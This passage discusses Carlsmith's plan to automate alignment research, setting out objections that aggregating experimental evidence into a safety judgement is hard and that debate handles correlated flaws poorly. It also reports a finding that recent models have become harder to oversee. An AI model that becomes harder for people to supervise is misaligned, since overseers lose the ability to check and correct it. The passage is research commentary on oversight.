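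Carlsmith's argument is convincing for most of the work, and the experiments so far support it, but it is weaker for the final judgement about safety. He accepts that turning many experimental results into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that people could do most of it for the first AI systems that do research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can do it reliably, and think existing methods such as debate have no good way to handle pieces of evidence that share the same flaws.

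Carlsmith's plan also requires automated experiments to improve supervision before anyone relies on AI for the conceptual work. Chan and colleagues say that using AI to oversee AI reliably is an unsolved problem, and report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. If that continues, automated researchers will have to improve supervision faster than new models make it harder.
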